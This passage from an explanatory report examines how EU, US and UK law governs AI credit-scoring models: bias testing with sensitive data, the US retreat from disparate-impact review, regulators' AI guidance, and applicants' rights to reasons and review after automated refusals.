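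These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the postponed uses, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the new date as 2 December 2027. According to the German trade report *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (IT Finanzmagazin, 2026), a bank that builds its own scoring system or substantially changes a purchased one counts as its provider. A bank that only uses the system is a deployer and mainly has to monitor it and keep people in charge of it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) also covers providers outside the EU that sell their systems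 there.

A duty to keep data as free of errors as possible is hard to reconcile with privacy methods that deliberately add errors, such as grouping incomes, blurring records or creating synthetic borrowers. Adding noise during training avoids this conflict because the records stay exact and only the model becomes slightly less accurate. This gives lenders that want both privacy and simpler compliance paperwork another reason to use this method. They would still have to declare the model's accuracy, though the Act sets no minimum AUC.

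The regulation also added Article 4a, in force since July 2026, which lets lenders use sensitive data to look for bias in exceptional cases and on strict conditions. The lender must be unable to do this with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must pseudonymise the sensitive data, control and document access, keep other parties away from the data, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed them. In a joint opinion in January, summarised by National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities had insisted that such processing remain strictly necessary.

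The condition about synthetic data should be easy to meet for credit models, because the generators that Zuo and colleagues tested often produced too few or too many defaulters. Anonymised counts of defaults by ethnic group might be enough for the test, but someone has to hold people's real answers about their ethnicity to produce those counts.

Deletion causes more difficulty because lenders retrain their models regularly, and a new version can be biased where the old one was not. A lender that deletes its ethnicity data after repairing one model has to collect it again to check the next. The bar on access by other parties raises a further problem when a bank uses a score built by a credit bureau, because the bank deals with the applicants but the bureau controls the model. Read literally, the law lets the bank test the score on its own customers but not send the bureau their ethnicity.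 The bank could send summary results, which would show that something is wrong but give the bureau little help in fixing it.

Article 4a allows banks that only deploy a system to test it but does not require them to. IT Finanzmagazin reports that Isaca, a professional association for IT auditors, still urges banks to start testing now because retraining a biased model and revising its data take months.

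### American regulators stop examining effects

While the EU was giving lenders a legal way to test for bias, US federal regulators were removing one of the main reasons to do it. American law distinguishes treating people differently because of their race from using a neutral rule that harms one race more. From 1977, Regulation B recognised the second kind of discrimination through an "effects test". Under this test, a neutral practice that disproportionately hurt a protected group could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not meet about as well in a less harmful way.

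This made remedies like the reweighing that Alcarva tested legally relevant. If an American lender's model approved a disadvantaged group far less often than other groups, the lender might have had to explain why it did not use a reweighed version that ranked applicants almost as well.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop relying on such claims. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, complied within months. The OCC (2025) announced in a bulletin that its examiners would no longer request or review a bank's own analysis of disparate impact, the usual name for these effects. Its handbook for examiners, *Fair Lending* (2023), now shows the passages on disparate impact struck through.

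The CFPB then changed Regulation B itself in a final rule published on 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July. According to KPMG's summary, the agency concluded that ECOA's wording "does not authorize disparate-impact liability". Intentional discrimination, including the deliberate use of a proxy, remains illegal. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and was looking for direct evidence of intent.

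Supporters of the CFPB's narrower rule argue from the text of ECOA. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law firm's blog, describes the old approach as well-intentioned but often stretched beyond the statute's clear language. The wording gives them a case. In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act partly because that Act forbids lenders and landlords to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, and ECOA has no such phrase. The NCLC, a consumer advocacy group, replies that Congress, the courts and regulators consistently accepted disparate impact under ECOA for 50 years. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB.

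Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, raised a practical objection in August. It told members of Congress that AI models discriminate largely through neutral proxies, so analysing their effects is often the only way to find the discrimination. That seems right for a model that nobody designed to disadvantage anyone, because an examiner who looks only for direct evidence of intent will find little.

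The effects test still applies to mortgages under the 2015 ruling, and states enforce their own laws. In July 2025 Massachusetts's attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest after alleging, among other things, that it had failed to test its models for unfair effects on Black and Hispanic applicants.

### The OCC's guidance on AI

In April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced their guidance on how banks should control their models (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). On 4 November the OCC added a framework for its examiners on "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI (OCC, 2026). The framework lists credit decisions among the uses it covers, but according to a footnote, it is meant mainly for generative AI and for agents that act on their own. Other models stay under the April guidance. The new framework therefore applies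 to a language model that reads bank statements and recommends refusing credit, but mostly not to an ordinary boosted-tree scorecard.

According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC's framework creates no enforceable standards and does not change banks' existing legal duties. In it, the OCC suggests that banks consider data minimisation, how representative their data are and how far they can explain outcomes. The OCC also acknowledges that a complex and opaque system may make an outcome harder to explain.

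*Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports Better Markets' complaint that the framework does not address models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason, and that it lets banks decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending. Phillip Basil, a director at Better Markets, added that the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible, and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

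Some of these criticisms are fair. The framework mentions the difficulty of explaining outcomes but gives examiners no standard for judging an explanation. It tells examiners that banks need not define a separate appetite for AI risk, yet suggests that boards may establish one. The complaint about boards is weaker, since the framework suggests that they assign responsibilities and name accountable executives, although it only says what they "may" do. Much of the concern about refusals should be directed at the April guidance, which covers most credit models.

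### Testing for racial bias without asking about race

An American lender wants to know whether its personal-loan model treats Black and white borrowers alike. It picks 2,000 matured loans to which the model gave a 10% probability of default. Half the borrowers are Black and half are white, but the lender does not know which are which. In fact, 8% of the Black borrowers and 12% of the white borrowers defaulted, so the lender charged Black borrowers for more risk than they posed.

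The lender can estimate race from surnames and addresses, as the platform that Coots and colleagues audited did, but uncertainty in the estimates makes the gap in default rates between Black and other borrowers look smaller than it is. Suppose 8.8% of 1,000 people who are each 80% likely to be Black defaulted, and 11.2% of 1,000 people who are each 20% likely to be Black did. If surname and address are related to default only through race, the lender can divide the 2.4-point difference by 0.6, the difference between the two probabilities, to get the true gap of four points.

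With 1,000 people in each set, chance would typically move the corrected figure by about 2.2 points in either direction, so the lender could not be confident that there was any gap. With 10,000 in each set, the typical error would fall to about 0.7 points.

Regulation B also has a narrow exception to the ban on asking. A lender may ask about race for a "self-test" of its own compliance if it tells people that they need not answer, why it is asking, and that the law forbids it to use the answer against them. If 40% of the 2,000 borrowers reply, 400 from each group, the measured gap would have a typical error of about 2.1 points, nearly the same as for the estimate from all 2,000 surnames. But those who reply may repay differently from those who don't, and no formula corrects for that difference.

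Regulation B largely shields the results of a lender's self-test from regulators and from applicants who sue, if the lender corrects any likely violation the test finds. It does not shield analyses of existing loan files, including those produced by the surname method. A lender that finds a problem this way has created evidence that a plaintiff could use. Federal examiners have now stopped asking for these analyses, so a cautious lender could decide that it is safest not to do them.

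A lender that looks for the error and finds it is still not allowed to add race to the model. It can search for permitted facts that account for the difference, such as a record of rent paid on time. According to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), the Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can themselves serve as proxies, so the lender would have to repeat the test. It can also train several models without race and compare their calibration for both groups. Choosing the best calibrated model is easier to defend than choosing the one that approves the most Black applicants, which might look like treating people differently because of race.

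A German lender may ask borrowers about their ethnic origin with their explicit consent, or process such data under Article 4a. The same conditions apply if it guesses ethnic origin from surnames, because the guess is also sensitive information. The United States mostly forbids lenders from asking but tolerates estimates, while the EU regulates both in the same way. British law specifically lets organisations process data on ethnic origin without consent to monitor equality of treatment, as long as they do not use the data to make decisions about particular people.

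### The duty to give reasons

A US lender that refuses an application must notify the applicant within 30 days and either state the specific principal reasons or explain how to request them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. If a model scored the application, the reasons must come from factors it scored. The official commentary on Regulation B advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

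With logistic regression, a lender can find the reasons for a decision by simple arithmetic. It compares each part of the applicant's risk score with that of a typical approved borrower and reports the largest differences. With boosted trees or a neural network, software has to estimate how much each variable contributed, and two methods can produce different lists of reasons. FinRegLab (2026) says machine learning reduces mistaken refusals but adds technical complexity. Better Markets argues that ECOA already requires accurate reasons whatever model the lender uses, and that regulators should not accept complexity as an excuse.

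European law reached a similar position through two cases about credit scores. Under the GDPR, people may generally refuse to be subject to a fully automated decision that significantly affects them, unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with their explicit consent. A woman who was refused a loan in Germany asked the credit bureau SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA kept the method secret and argued that it only supplied information, while the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the bureau would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know the method.

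The second case began with a phone contract worth ten euros a month. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts that an Austrian operator rejected a customer because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and she asked how the firm had reached it. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that the firm must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. The firm cannot satisfy this by handing over the algorithm or describing every computational step. The court suggested that showing how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. If the firm claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the firm's interest against hers.

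Researchers doubt that such explanations help much. SmarterArticles describes work from 2026 in which a Polish legal scholar calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", and three German researchers show that the most popular methods cannot reveal whether an individual decision was wrong. The criticism is sound up to a point, because a method that explains a model's output doesn't test whether the model is right. But a person who learns that the lender recorded an old debt as unpaid can check that record, which is enough to make the right to an explanation valuable.

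In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the rules on automated decisions, and the ICO confirms that its data protection provisions are now in force. Lenders no longer need consent, contractual necessity or a law specifically allowing it to make most decisions without meaningful human involvement. They must tell applicants about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data. The SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings came after Brexit, so British courts may take account of them but need not follow them.

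### Refusals that nobody can explain

Mixing columns to protect privacy can undermine these rights. The earlier applicant, who has a low income and high debt, gets a risk score of 1.4 from those two values. If the lender refuses anyone scoring above 1.0 and has the original columns, it can explain that cutting debt by 0.44 standard deviations would have changed the decision.

A lender that has only the mixed columns M1 and M2 can report that M2 would have had to be 0.43 higher. To raise M2 by that much without changing M1, the applicant would have to earn 0.34 standard deviations more and owe 0.26 less. A notice that M2 was too low would probably not count as a specific reason under Regulation B or an intelligible explanation under the GDPR.

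A lender that mixes each new applicant's columns itself knows the mixing weights, so it can translate its reasons back into the original columns and has no excuse for a meaningless notice. If an outside firm does the mixing and returns only the masked columns or a finished score, the lender must still give reasons, but only the firm has the information needed to work them out. The SCHUFA ruling closed a similar gap in Europe. An American lender should insist on a contract that obliges the firm to supply reasons in plain terms, or not use the score to refuse anyone.

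Suppose noise added in training raises Ben's PD from 9.5% to 10.4%, so the lender refuses him. A notice that cites his debts describes the model truthfully, but he would have got the loan if the random numbers had come out differently. He has no factual error to correct, and no law discussed here requires the lender to mention the noise.

Human review can limit the harm. In the earlier example, noise changed 16 decisions, about four-fifths of them within one point of the cut-off. A lender that sent the 40 applicants in that range to a loan officer would catch most of the affected applicants, but the officer would need evidence beyond the score to judge them any better.

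### What an applicant can ask for after a refusal

Ben's rights depend on where he applies. The EU column covers consumer loans under the new directive. Its rights apply whenever the lender's assessment involves automated processing, even if a person makes the final decision.

| | United States | EU | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Specific principal reasons, in the notice or on request within 60 days | Clear explanation of the assessment and of the logic of the automated processing | Meaningful information about the logic of a fully automated decision |
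| Name of the credit bureau | Yes, if the lender relied on its report | Yes, if the refusal resulted from a database check | Yes, if the refusal resulted from its information |
| Copy of the file | Free bureau report on request within 60 days | Free copy of personal data, normally within a month | Free copy of personal data, normally within a month |
| Correction of errors | Bureau must investigate a dispute, normally within 30 days | Lender and bureau must correct inaccurate data | Lender and bureau must correct inaccurate data |
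| Review by a person | No general federal right | Yes | Yes, after a fully automated decision |

In the United States, PYMNTS notes, an applicant refused credit after a rent history check has different rights depending on how the lender got the history. If it came from a credit bureau, the applicant can get the report and the score, and have any mistake investigated. If it came from another outside source, such as a landlord, the applicant can ask in writing for the nature of the information. If the applicant shared it, they are entitled only to the reasons for the refusal that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act guarantees.

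That gap will matter more as lenders turn to bank records. International Banker describes how a model can reduce a year of transactions to measures such as average income, how much that income varies and how often the account is overdrawn. Even if the bank's records are accurate, the lender's software may mistake a transfer from Ben's savings for a salary, or miss the wages from a second job. To find such an error, Ben needs to see the calculated figures as well as the transactions. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling gives a European applicant a good argument for obtaining those figures, because it covers how the firm used the data. An American applicant might learn only that the lender considered the income insufficient, and would have to guess that the software had miscounted it.
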